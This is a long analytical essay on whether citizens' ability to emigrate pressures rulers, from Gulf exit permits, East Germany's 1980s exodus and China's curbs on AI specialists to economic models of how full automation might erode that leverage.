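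Qatar dropped the exit permit for most workers in October 2018 and extended the change to domestic workers and several other groups in January 2020. It needed foreign labor as much as ever, since it was preparing to host the 2022 football World Cup. But the tournament had drawn unwelcome attention to working conditions, and in 2014 trade unionists had brought a complaint against Qatar at the International Labour Organization. Restricting exit had become more damaging to Qatar, as it had to the Soviet Union when Congress threatened its trade. Kuwait, which was under less scrutiny, moved in the opposite direction in July 2025, when it began requiring foreigners who work for private companies to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

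V-Dem's rating covers only a country's own citizens, so it would not reflect any of this. It is also a single overall score, so a country that lets nearly everyone travel but stops particular critics can look fairly open.

Saudi Arabia restricts the movement of some of its own citizens. Freedom House interviewed 31 people from Saudi Arabia and four other countries who had experienced such controls. It concluded that autocrats also impose them on the families of people they target, as collective punishment. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because everyone interviewed had been affected. But a government that forbids a critic's sister to travel is unlikely to be doing so because it needs her work.

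Gulf governments treat their citizens better than they treat foreigners. Daoud notes that Kuwait planned to raise fuel prices for foreign residents only, and that the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, defended new taxes as a way to recover money from foreigners and spend it on citizens. Fear of losing citizens could be part of the reason, since a threat to leave can influence a government even if no one emigrates.

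The events of 2011 suggest that Gulf rulers worried more about protest than about emigration. Oil money had not made the Saudi government indifferent to its citizens, and as uprisings toppled rulers elsewhere in the Arab world, the government announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. There was no sign that Saudis were about to emigrate in large numbers.

### How far does the comparison go?

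An oil state's revenue depends much less on its people's work, but the state still needs workers to drill wells, clean, cook, build and nurse. Gulf monarchies can hire foreigners for most of these jobs, and even for some military ones. Turkmenistan and Venezuela rely much more on their own people. All of these states need police officers and officials whom their rulers can trust, and it would be dangerous if many of those officers and officials left, however much oil there was.

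Oil income is also unreliable. In 2015, after prices had fallen, Saudi Arabia was at risk of going "completely broke" within two years, and its government responded with a plan to make the economy less dependent on oil. Rulers who expect to need productive citizens later have a reason to keep them now. That need remains. Daoud cites International Monetary Fund estimates that the oil price the Gulf monarchies together needed to pay for their imports and the money foreign workers send home rose from $47 a barrel in 2016 to $64 by 2024.

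Falling rent did not restore citizens' leverage in Venezuela or Turkmenistan, even though a ruler with less rent might be expected to depend on their work again. Both governments had less to offer people for staying, and neither gave up much power. Other rulers look for a new source of rent. Oil income in Bahrain fell from around 30 percent of GDP in the early 1990s to less than 10 percent in the early 2020s. Over roughly the same period, the government enlarged the country by 14 percent with land reclaimed from the sea, some of which it could sell to foreign developers. Daoud thinks rulers in the region would rather find another windfall than share power, because money is easier to give up.

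These cases do not support the prediction that a ruler who doesn't need people's labor will let them leave. Qatar gives its citizens wide freedom to travel, Turkmenistan stops people at the airport, and Sitaula's estimates suggest that growing oil income makes little difference on its own. A government's repressiveness is a far better predictor of whether people can leave.

The prediction that leaving puts little pressure on these governments holds up better, though the evidence for it is thin. Venezuela's rulers lost a quarter of the population without offering much to keep the rest, and Turkmenistan's government cut benefits while people were trying to get out. Oil doesn't fully explain their indifference, since East Germany had no oil and desperately needed its workers, yet it built a wall rather than offer them what they were leaving to find.

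## What would full automation change in a ruler's calculation?

Oil states still need people to drill, nurse and guard, and their oil can run out. A government that relied on machines for both revenue and labor might have neither problem. No such government exists yet, so predictions about it rest on economic models and on comparisons with states that need their people less than most do.

### Why states have needed their people

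*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, distinguishes two ways people keep a state working roughly in their interest. They can influence it on purpose, for example by voting, but they also do so without trying, because the state needs things from them. The second kind is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

A state needs labor, taxes and people to serve in its army and police. A country that competes with others economically has to educate its workers, and one that wants a motivated army has a reason to give ordinary people political rights. According to the paper, needs like these helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within two generations.

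Security forces also restrain a ruler more directly. If the government does too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, unless machines can do that work. Taxes on AI profits would also give a state less reason to care whether its citizens were healthy, skilled and productive.

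The paper's chapter on the state does not discuss emigration, so its implications for borders have to be inferred. People who leave take their labor, taxes and military service with them all at once. If a state takes notice of people because it needs these things, automation should weaken a threat to leave for the same reason it weakens a strike. The argument implies much less about whether the state would let people go, because a ruler who loses interest in people may still keep the border closed.

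### AI income and oil income

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops the comparison with oil, arguing that governments look after people because people bring in money and because they can help or threaten whoever is in power. Oil weakens the first motive by giving the state another source of money. It supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, all corporate taxes together averaged 11.5 percent of revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect taxes on AI companies and the firms that use their products to grow until ordinary budgets look more like those of oil exporters.

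They also expect AI to weaken the motive more than oil does, because AI and robots could do even the jobs an oil state still needs people for. AI also can't run out the way oil can, so a country would have less reason to prepare its people for other work.

Drago and Laine write about people leaving companies. Technology firms offer their staff high pay, free meals and laundry service, partly to stop them from going to a competitor. Being able to leave gives these workers leverage, in one of the settings Hirschman first had in mind. The chapter that sets out the argument doesn't extend the point to countries. The natural extension is that a government, like a firm, would stop offering people reasons to stay once it could get the same work from a machine.

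The comparison with oil is weaker in one respect, because oil lies under a particular country, while the profits from AI may end up almost anywhere. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, point out that most leading AI companies belong to a handful of rich countries, and that multinational firms can move their profits to low-tax countries. A government without AI companies of its own might have less use for its workers and also lose the taxes they pay on their wages, without gaining anything comparable to an oil income.

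Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax to deal with this. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies bill their customers by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that bill and go to the country where the customer uses the model. If it worked, a country without any data centers could collect some income from AI.

### What a worker adds when machines can do the job

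Restrepo's model describes more exactly what a country would lose when workers left. It divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, which probably includes producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, has to keep expanding, or become enormously expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or customer support, is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. In the long run machines take on every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back the rest of the economy. Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people.

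The wage for a job that machines also do settles at

A × C

where C is the computing power it takes to replicate the worker and A is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces. Suppose that replicating a nurse takes 50 units and that each unit produces 1,000 a year. A hospital will pay a human nurse up to 50,000, since above that the machine is cheaper. Jobs that only people do pay less than their own limit, or firms would automate them.

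If the country later has a thousand times as much computing power, the nurse still earns 50,000. Output has grown roughly a thousandfold, so labor's share of it has fallen close to zero even though wages haven't fallen.

The change matters even more when many people leave together. The table compares two imaginary economies before and after half the workers emigrate, each starting with an output of 100. In the first, output comes from multiplying labor and computing power, and workers earn 60 percent of all income, which *Gradual Disempowerment* gives as the long-standing figure for the United States. In the second, output comes from adding labor and computing power, as in Restrepo's long run, and workers earn 1 percent.

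| | Before AGI | Long after AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | Falls from 100 to 66 | Falls from 100 to 99.5 |
| Income of the machines' owners | Falls from 40 to 26 | Stays at 99 |
| Income of the workers who remain | Rises from 30 to 40 | Stays at 0.5 |

In the first economy, owners lose a third of their income because their machines produce less with fewer workers. The remaining workers earn a third more because labor is scarcer. Owners therefore have good reason to ask the government to close the border or make the country a better place for workers. In the second economy, owners lose nothing when workers leave, so they have no reason to ask for either. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that "we would not be missed" in a world with AGI.

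Losing scientists also hurts a country today because new ideas raise everyone's productivity. In the growth models that Restrepo builds on, ideas come from people, so population size limits how fast technology can improve. Once machines can do all scientific work, the growth of computing power determines how fast technology improves. A country that lost a physicist would then lose one contributor to research done mostly by machines.

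### A small loss can still matter

In Restrepo's economy, a departure always reduces what the economy can produce. When the nurse leaves, her hospital has to use 50 units of computing power that could have produced something else. That loss can matter to a ruler even if it is tiny relative to a vast automated economy, because the ruler has no reason to compare one nurse with the whole economy. In Clark and colleagues' game, the government compares what it gains by keeping her with what it would have to give up to keep her.

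Suppose a worker is worth 3,000 a year to the treasury and will leave unless the government cancels an unfair annual fee of 1,000. A ruler who cares about money should cancel the fee, however large the economy is. She has leverage in this dispute as long as she earns a taxable wage.

Political concessions may be different, because a ruler's expected loss from granting them can grow with the economy. Suppose that letting one more person criticize the government freely raises the ruler's yearly risk of losing power by one in ten million. If holding power is worth 10 billion a year, the expected loss is 1,000, which the ruler would accept to keep someone whose work is worth 3,000. If automation makes holding power worth a trillion a year and her work is still worth 3,000, the expected loss is 100,000, and the ruler would rather let her leave. Her threat to leave then no longer protects her freedom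 to speak.

This example extends Restrepo's model, which has no ruler in it, and the numbers are invented. A very rich ruler might also feel safer and mind criticism less. But the example shows how people could keep their jobs and wages and still lose influence, because what they want from the government has become more expensive to grant.

### A resident in the government's budget

The treasury doesn't receive what a person produces, only the tax on it. Irwin and colleagues note that taxes on labor are the largest source of government revenue, and they use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that such taxes can raise. As a share of GDP, the maximum is

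s / (1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of income and ε describes how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum falls from 37.5 percent of GDP when labor's share is 60 percent to about 1 percent when labor's share is 1 percent.

What this means for a single resident depends on what happens to her own income. The following yearly figures are only illustrative.

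| Resident | Pays in tax | Costs the state | If she leaves, the treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 12,000 | 9,000 | Loses 3,000 |
| Has no income and lives on state support | 0 | 15,000 | Saves 15,000 |
| Lives on state support and pays a 20 percent tax out of it when she spends it | 3,000 | 15,000 | Saves 12,000 |
| Owns machines and takes them with her | 20,000 | 9,000 | Loses 11,000 |
| Owns machines that stay behind and remain taxable | 20,000 | 9,000 | Saves 9,000 |

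The first row describes a resident whose work a government would like to keep. In the second, the same person has lost her job to a machine and the state supports her. Her departure would save the treasury 15,000 a year, so threatening to leave would put no financial pressure on the government. In the game, L, the government's gain from keeping her, has become negative, at least financially. A country that admitted her on the same terms would take on the 15,000, which may be a bigger obstacle to leaving than her own government.

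Writers on AI disagree about which of these two rows better describes the future. Drago and Laine fear that most people will be unable to earn even enough to live on. Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. He reasons that a small, representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what such a group produced before. If their work were worth less than that in the wider economy, moving them to the zone would raise total output, and a competitive economy would make that move. The result concerns workers' total earnings, so some workers could still lose a great deal.

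The argument assumes that labor and computing power are the only scarce resources. People in the zone would also need land and energy, and Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if they have to compete with machines for these. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable in a rich economy. Restrepo replies in effect that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy too. If Restrepo is right, many people will stay in the first row, and the treasury will lose a little money if they leave.

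The table overstates how much the treasury saves when someone leaves, because some of the spending per head goes on things like roads and courts, which cost about the same with one person fewer. If these account for 4,000 of the 9,000 spent on the worker, the treasury saves only 5,000 when she leaves and is 7,000 worse off overall. When the person on state support leaves, it saves 11,000 rather than 15,000.

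The table also covers only one year, so a negative figure does not mean that someone costs the state money over a lifetime. Children may later pay back what they cost at first, and pensioners have often paid already. Full automation would be a larger change because a child who cost the state money might never earn a taxable wage.

A consumption tax does little to restore a resident's value. Irwin and colleagues, following Korinek and Lockwood, think governments should rely mainly on such taxes while people are still the main consumers but earn a shrinking share of income. In the third row, however, the state gives a resident 15,000 and gets 3,000 back when she spends it, so it has only recovered part of its own money. Her spending would bring in new revenue only if she had income from a source other than the state.

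The ruler also decides whether to pay the 15,000. An autocrat could cut off the support, and then the departure of someone with no income would save only whatever else the state spent on her. The idea that rulers would be glad to see unemployed people leave therefore fits governments that feel obliged to support everyone, and most of those governments don't lock people in.

If the payments continue, they give the state new power over people. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that when a government distributes most people's income, people lose economic influence over the government and it gains influence over them. A worker can threaten to take her work elsewhere, but someone who lives on a state payment that stops at the border has little to threaten with and would lose that income by leaving.

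### Jobs, property and votes

People might remain more valuable to a ruler than the second row implies. Customers may want humans to do certain jobs, such as caring for patients or performing music. Restrepo doubts that this preference would always hold. Someone might not insist on a human therapist if a machine that matched the world's best were available at any hour. But such a machine might use too much computing power to be worth running, in which case people would keep the job.

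Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's suggestion that most of today's jobs may never be important enough to automate, because computing power would have better uses, such as mastering fusion energy. If so, much of the workforce could keep its present jobs and go on paying income tax.

Drago and Laine accept that people may prefer human workers but doubt that this preference will keep humans employed. Most parents would like a human teacher for their children, yet a state that has no use for educated workers has little reason to fund schools. Their argument is strongest for jobs that governments pay for. A barber, by contrast, needs only customers with money, though their number depends on who owns the machines.

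The second way people could remain valuable is by owning computing power. In Restrepo's model, nearly all income eventually goes to its owners, so a population that owned a lot of it would pay a lot of tax. Restrepo suggests either redistributing the gains through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing the returns.

How much pressure leaving puts on rulers would depend partly on how the country shares the returns. If citizens owned their shares outright and could move them abroad, they could afford to leave, and the state would lose revenue when they did, as in the fourth row of the table. If citizens lost their shares when they emigrated, leaving would make them poorer and the state would gain. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian, but it belongs to the state, and emigrants can't take a share with them.

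The pressure an owner can put on a government by leaving depends on whether the machines leave too. A data center is expensive to move, but its legal owner may be able to shift the profits abroad without moving it. A threat to take money abroad could therefore still work after a threat to leave in person no longer did, and the people who owned the most would be the ones able to make it. Adam Smith's argument about movable wealth would then apply to a much smaller group of people.

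Votes are a third source of value, and each counts the same no matter how much the voter earns. *The Intelligence Curse* cites research finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that fairly democratic ones did not, and it concludes that democracy is probably necessary to stop governments from neglecting people whose labor they don't need.

Votes, however, add little to the leverage of exit. A governing party would not want its supporters to emigrate, but it might welcome the departure of people who vote against it, who are the most likely to threaten to leave. Citizens who leave may also lose the right to vote or find it hard to vote from abroad. Voters who want something from an automated state would usually do better to stay and use their voice.

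That voice could weaken too, even if elections continue. Politicians may come to depend on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that citizens would find the resulting laws harder to understand or criticize. This is a forecast, and a country could still choose to keep people in charge of its laws.

### How far automation has gone

One measure to watch is labor's share of income, which should fall toward zero in Restrepo's model. In the United States it stayed near 60 percent for more than a century, so a lasting fall to 40 or 30 percent would be a sign that workers were becoming less necessary to the economy as a whole. Drago and Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, would look at government revenue, and would begin to worry when the budgets of ordinary countries depended on AI companies as heavily as Norway's depends on oil.

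Employment may change sooner than either of these, and studies published in 2026 reached different results. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total headcount has not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (*StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, November 2026).

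These figures describe early, partial automation. AI may already be making it harder for some young people to start a career, but governments still get much of their revenue from people's work, so most workers remain in the first row of the budget table.

A young person who can't find a first job may be worth less to the treasury than an older worker in the same field. Young adults are also often the most willing to emigrate, as they were in East Germany. If AI mainly reduces demand for beginners, the people whose threat to leave is most credible could be among the first a government becomes willing to lose. The employment studies do not test this, and a government that expected those beginners to become useful later would still want to keep them.

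### China's limits on travel by AI specialists

While AI may be making some workers less valuable, it has made a few people extremely valuable, and the Chinese government has begun to control when they can go abroad. In 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal how far Chinese technology had advanced, or that the Americans might detain them and use them as a bargaining chip.

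In 2026 the advice became a formal restriction. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before traveling abroad. Similar controls had long applied to senior officials and to executives of state companies with access to confidential information. Some top researchers also had to hand their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

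By September the government had extended the approval requirement to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips, and officials planned to add more people to the list over time, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), which cited Bloomberg. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, noted that the measures were not a complete ban on travel and that it was unclear whether they covered the families of every restricted specialist. All of these reports rest on unnamed sources, and the government has published no list.

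China has published a separate regulation, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4 lets ministries bar citizens who have broken technology export rules from leaving, if the violation may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The same article limits some other exit bans to between six months and three years but sets no limit for this one. The authorities must normally give the citizen written reasons but may withhold them if national security could suffer.

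The law firm Han Kun (2026) reads the regulation as requiring an actual violation, so an AI engineer's occupation or employer is not enough to justify a ban. The reported approval system is broader because it applies to people who have not been accused of anything. Ordinary citizens remain largely free to travel, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), and China's internet regulator has tried to reassure them that the new rules are not aimed at them.

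This is roughly what we would expect if the value of keeping people were becoming concentrated in a small group. In one version of Restrepo's transition to AGI, machines suddenly become able to do some tasks but still can't do others. Workers who can do the remaining tasks earn large premiums until machines can do those too. Leading AI engineers may now be in that position. If AI systems became able to do all of their work, the premium would disappear, along with the government's economic reason for keeping them at home.

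Concern about secrecy explains the same restrictions at least as well. An AI company loses very little labor when an engineer takes a two-week holiday, but the engineer can reveal a great deal in that time. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) connects the September rules with Chinese concern about losing technology to the United States, and notes that in April China blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company based in Singapore with Chinese roots. A government worried about secrets would restrict engineers' travel even if they were easy to replace. It would also have reason to keep those restrictions for some time after machines took over the engineers' work, because their knowledge would still be useful to a rival.

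The family restrictions fit either motive. The government is unlikely to need the labor of an executive's children, but an executive whose children are in China is likely to come back from a trip abroad. Staying abroad is much easier if the family has come too.

Nothing in these reports suggests that the specialists have gained influence over the government by being hard to replace. The state has responded to the risk of losing them by making it harder for them to leave, as the game predicts when guarding someone costs less than the person is worth. *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an essay from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recommends that Australia and its partners keep their specialists with better funding and a sense of civic purpose. A government that followed this advice would give specialists something in return for staying, so they would benefit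 from being able to leave.

China's controls may also lead some people to leave sooner. According to InternetUA, Chinese specialists with international ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A student who expects to become a leading researcher has a reason to leave before the government considers her important enough to need permission. China would then keep its current experts but lose some future ones.

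## What would departures still cost a ruler who needs no workers?

Even if a ruler no longer needed anyone's work, departures could damage the ruler's public standing, expose secrets, and encourage more people to leave. Emigrants can organize against the ruler from abroad, and foreign governments may punish a ruler who stops people from leaving. Some rulers also want subjects out of pride or belief.

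Hardly anyone acting alone can threaten a ruler with these consequences. An East German surgeon in 1955 could hope for favors because a hospital needed her. If her work had been worth nothing, her departure would have embarrassed nobody, though a thousand such departures in a week might have. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving is often the only collective action open to ordinary people under authoritarian rule. If their work stopped mattering, most people could pressure a ruler only by leaving in large numbers or by provoking a reaction among those who stayed.

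### Departures that encourage more departures

East Germany gives the best evidence of what happens when a closed state suddenly lets many more people leave. In 1983 it was close to bankruptcy because Western lenders had boycotted the communist bloc over the repression in Poland. West Germany agreed to two loans of a billion marks each and in return asked for easier emigration, among other things. The Soviet Union wanted a disarmament agreement with the West and pressed East Germany to make humanitarian concessions. That September the government allowed anyone with family abroad to apply to leave. People cited even very distant relatives, and first-time applications rose from about 10,000 a year to 57,600 in 1984.

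Hans Lueders, in *A Little Lift in the Iron Curtain* (2025), calculates that about 65,200 more people left East Germany in 1984 and 1985 than would have left at the earlier rate. The government still chose who went, and used the occasion to get rid of people it regarded as criminals and enemies. But many of those who left were useful workers. In the first half of 1983, 40 percent of emigrants were pensioners. In the same months of 1984, three-quarters were of working age, and nearly half were skilled or semi-skilled workers. The government had built a wall to keep its workforce, but now gave up some of those workers in the hope of calming the country.

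Lueders tested whether the country did become quieter using the prosecutors' crime database, which covers eight of the years between 1976 and 1989. The difference-in-differences analysis split counties into those with above-median and below-median emigration in 1984, and measured how the gap in crime between the two groups changed afterwards. This removes the effect of anything that affected all counties equally, and of any permanent differences between them. The method assumes that crime in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the emigration. Ordinary and border-related crimes had done so in earlier years, but other political crimes had done so less clearly.

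| Crime in high-emigration counties, relative to the others | In 1985 | Over all the later years |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crimes, such as theft | Down about 6 percent | Down about 9 percent |
| Illegal border crossing, including attempts | Down about 15 percent | Up more than 200 percent |
| Other political crimes | Down about 13 percent | No clear change |

The policy worked for about a year. By 1987 border crimes were rising fast in the places that had lost the most people. Nationwide, recorded border crimes rose from about 5,000 a year before the wave to more than 13,200 after it. Stricter policing probably doesn't explain the increase, because the number of Stasi officers working on border crossings stayed about the same and more people were getting across. Petitions about exit visas also rose by about half in the high-emigration counties.

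The fall in ordinary crime is less certain than the rise in border crime. The fall disappears when Lueders counts crimes per resident, so part of it may reflect a smaller population. The later years also include 1989, when the whole country was in turmoil, but border crime had begun rising well before then.

Lueders gives two reasons why emigration led to further emigration. Emigrants kept in touch with friends and relatives and made it easier for them to follow. People also noticed that neighbors who had defied the government got out, and concluded that defiance worked. An internal government report estimated that "every permitted exit generates, as a rule, one or two new applicants".

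A little arithmetic shows why this was dangerous. Suppose each departure produces r new applicants and the government eventually approves a share a of them. One departure then leads to

r × a

further departures, and to r × (1 − a) people who have asked to leave and been refused. In the East Berlin files from the 1980s, 54 percent of applicants got out in the end. If r was between 1 and 2, each departure led to between 0.5 and 1.1 more, so the process was close to sustaining itself. It also created between 0.5 and 0.9 refused applicants, who had already come into conflict with the state and had little to lose by trying the border.

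Automation would not stop emigrants from writing home, so r might not change much. But the trouble in East Germany came largely from people who had been refused permission to leave. A ruler who didn't mind losing workers could approve everyone, so nobody would be left waiting with a grievance. Automation would therefore reduce this trouble for a ruler willing to let a large part of the population go, though it would remain if the ruler wanted to keep some of the applicants.

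### Flight and protest in 1989

For most of East Germany's history, leaving seemed to weaken protest, because critics went west and little organized opposition formed at home. *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (Hirschman, 1993) examines how leaving and protest came to reinforce each other in 1989.

Hungary began dismantling the fence on its Austrian border in May. On 11 September it let East Germans through, and 15,000 reached the West within three days. Thousands of others took refuge in West German embassies in Prague and Warsaw. In Leipzig, people waiting for exit visas gathered outside the Nikolai Church after the Monday service and chanted that they wanted out. On 4 September someone answered, "I'm staying here," and a week later a crowd was chanting, "We're staying here," according to a passage of Hirschman's essay quoted in *Albert Hirschman on liberalism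 and nationalism*. Activists later told Hirschman that the slogan could also mean "you won't get rid of us", which was a threat to a government that had spent years sending its critics abroad.

The two groups were rather hostile to each other at first but eventually marched together under the slogan "We are the people". In Dresden the change took only days. Police violently cleared would-be emigrants from the area around the railway station, which led to riots and further demonstrations. On 8 October a crowd sat down in a nearby square, and a young priest persuaded a police official to let the protesters choose representatives.

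Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the exodus gave protesters a focal point, an event so widely known that strangers could respond to it together without organizing first. Pfaff thinks people under such close surveillance needed a trigger from outside the political system before they could rise up. Gehlbach suggests that the government's failure to stop the exodus may also have led people to conclude that the authorities had become less able or less willing to crack down.

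In East Germany, emigration helped protest only up to a point. Gehlbach cites a comparison of counties by Pfaff and Kim, in which protest increased with emigration where few people left and decreased with it where many did. A few departures may start an argument about why people are leaving, but when many people leave, fewer remain to protest.

### Lost workers or frightened leaders?

The exodus did hurt the economy. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* (Bleiker, 1993) describes factories, hospitals and public transport that broke down or barely functioned, and army units that could not fill the gaps. Bleiker cites an estimate that every 10,000 emigrants cost the economy ten billion marks, or a million marks each, which presumably covers their whole working lives. Günter Schabowski, a member of East Germany's Politburo, recalled that the leadership believed the regime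 could not survive prolonged mass emigration.

Protest seems to have been the more immediate pressure. Bleiker points out that the largest demonstrations came just before each major decision.

| Demonstrations | What the leadership did next |
|---|---|
| 120,000 people in Leipzig on 16 October | Forced out Erich Honecker, who had led the country since 1971, on 18 October |
| 300,000 in Leipzig on 23 October, and more than 400,000 in many cities a week later | Removed most of the remaining hardliners |
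| More than half a million in East Berlin on 4 November | The government and the Politburo resigned on 7 and 8 November, and the border opened on 9 November |

Crowd figures are rough. Bleiker reports that nearly half a million people marched in Leipzig just after the Berlin demonstration, while Lohmann puts the Leipzig peak at more than 300,000, on 6 November. It is also impossible to separate the effect of the protests from that of the departures by the order of events, because about 10,000 people a day were leaving by then, and opening the border was a response to them as much as to the marchers.

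Comparisons with other cases suggest that lost labor was not enough to bring down the East German government. About 340,000 people left East Germany in 1989, roughly 2 percent of the population, and many left only after the Wall had opened. The country had lost about a sixth of its people before 1961, yet the party stayed in power. Venezuela lost a quarter of its people, and its president stayed in power until American forces removed him. In Czechoslovakia, the communists gave up power within weeks of the first mass protests in November 1989, although few Czechs and Slovaks had fled.

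The biggest change since East Germany's last major uprising, in 1953, was in Soviet policy. Soviet troops had crushed that revolt, but Gorbachev no longer offered them to allied governments. The most plausible account of 1989 is that the sight of people leaving did much to start the protests, the protests brought down the leaders, and the shortage of workers made the crisis harder for the government to wait out.

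Full automation would have removed part of this pressure, because machines would have kept the hospitals open and the trams running. It would also have made the threat of a general strike ineffective, and Schabowski remembered the pressure as greatest when protesters made that threat. But the pressure from the scenes at the embassies and the crowds in Leipzig did not depend on the state needing workers.

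Automation might make departures better evidence that people reject their rulers. East German officials could say that West Germany was luring people away with higher wages. If machines did all the work and emigrants had to give up a state income to leave, that excuse would be less convincing. As long as public rejection could still harm the ruler, automation would not lessen the damage departures do by revealing it, and could increase it.

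### Did the collapse prove that the regime depended on its people?

In Clark and colleagues' game-theoretic model, a government gives in to a threat to leave only if it depends on its citizens. East Germany's fall soon after its citizens gained a way out therefore seems to prove that it had depended on them all along.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because a government can also give way when p, the harm from ignoring protest, is high enough. In 1989 leaving became easier just as the loss of Soviet support made protest more dangerous to the regime, so a government might have given way out of fear of its people, whether or not it valued them.

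Fear better explains what the leaders did in September and October. While tens of thousands were leaving and the protests were still fairly small, Honecker refused to reform. At the start of October the party newspaper told readers to shed no tears for the emigrants. On 9 October 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, and three days later the Politburo declared on the same newspaper's front page that "socialism needs everybody". The emigrants were not much more useful than they had been ten days earlier, so the change probably came from growing fear of the people who had stayed.

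According to Gehlbach, Honecker's successors may also have minded the exodus more than he had. That would have encouraged people to organize, because they could expect to win more. If so, one cannot tell from the collapse how dependent the regime had been in earlier years.

The regime did depend on its people in a much broader sense. Bleiker draws on Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who thought every government rests on the consent of the governed and collapses if they withdraw it. By that standard, a government depends on police officers who follow orders and clerks who come to work. But it can depend on people in this way without valuing each citizen enough to make concessions to keep them from emigrating.

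East Germany was also unusually vulnerable to embarrassment from emigration. A larger and richer German state next door offered its people citizenship, so every departure cast doubt on the need for a separate East German state. Venezuela's existence as a country doesn't depend on which government runs it. Most rulers would therefore lose less from a visible exodus than Honecker did.

### Exiles, secrets and foreign penalties

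Opponents are usually less dangerous to a ruler abroad, where they can speak freely but cannot hold mass protests in the capital. The departures of 1984 badly weakened East German opposition groups, as the security services had intended. Rulers still often worry about what their opponents will do abroad. East German emigrants joined West German human rights groups, which gave them money and information. In 1961 the United States armed Cuban exiles and sent them to overthrow Fidel Castro. The exiles failed at the Bay of Pigs, and Cuba's communists were still in power sixty years later, despite a large and well-connected exile community in Florida.

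Automation could let exiles produce broadcasts and translations more cheaply and reach more people at home. It could also help governments watch and harass exiles, which many already do by other means. Freedom House recorded 735 incidents of governments pursuing their critics abroad between 2014 and 2021. It is hard to say which side would gain more, but the harm exiles can do to a ruler doesn't depend on whether they used to have useful jobs.

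As automation advanced, the harm to a ruler from losing secrets would probably rise and then fall. In a partly automated state, a few people would know how to switch off the machines that run the economy and the police, and a rival would pay a great deal for that knowledge. If machines later designed and maintained their own successors, fewer and fewer people would know anything worth telling. Even when the risk was greatest, it would give a ruler reason to keep only a small group of insiders and their families in the country, and would give someone like a bus driver no leverage.

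Foreign penalties work differently, because foreign governments impose them when a ruler stops people from leaving. They raise k, the cost of keeping the border shut. West Germany's loans did this to East Germany in 1983, as the American trade amendment had done to the Soviet Union a decade earlier. Such pressure works on governments that need something from abroad. A country that made its own chips and generated its own power could ignore more of it. But a country whose entire economy ran on imported chips might be more exposed to a boycott than East Germany was, and would have to let people leave if its suppliers insisted.

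### North Korea and the wish for subjects

North Korea shows that a government may try hard to keep people even when their work is worth very little. During the famine of the 1990s, at least several hundred thousand people died and many factories stood idle. Each departure left one fewer person to feed, so a ruler who cared only about labor would have had good reason to open the border. But the government kept unauthorized departure a crime, though hungry guards took bribes and many people slipped into China. Sitaula uses North Korea to illustrate the link between closed borders and the concentration of power in one leader.

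A United Nations inquiry reported in 2014 that North Koreans sent back by China faced especially severe punishment, including political prison camps and execution, if they had met South Koreans or had contact with churches. Speaking to a missionary did not make a farmworker more useful on the farm, so the authorities were evidently afraid of what returning emigrants had learned and might repeat.

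In 1997 Hwang Jang-yop, a North Korean party secretary in his seventies who had helped create the official ideology, defected to South Korea. The economy hardly needed him, but his defection might make other people wonder why they should live by the ideology when a man who helped create it no longer wanted to.

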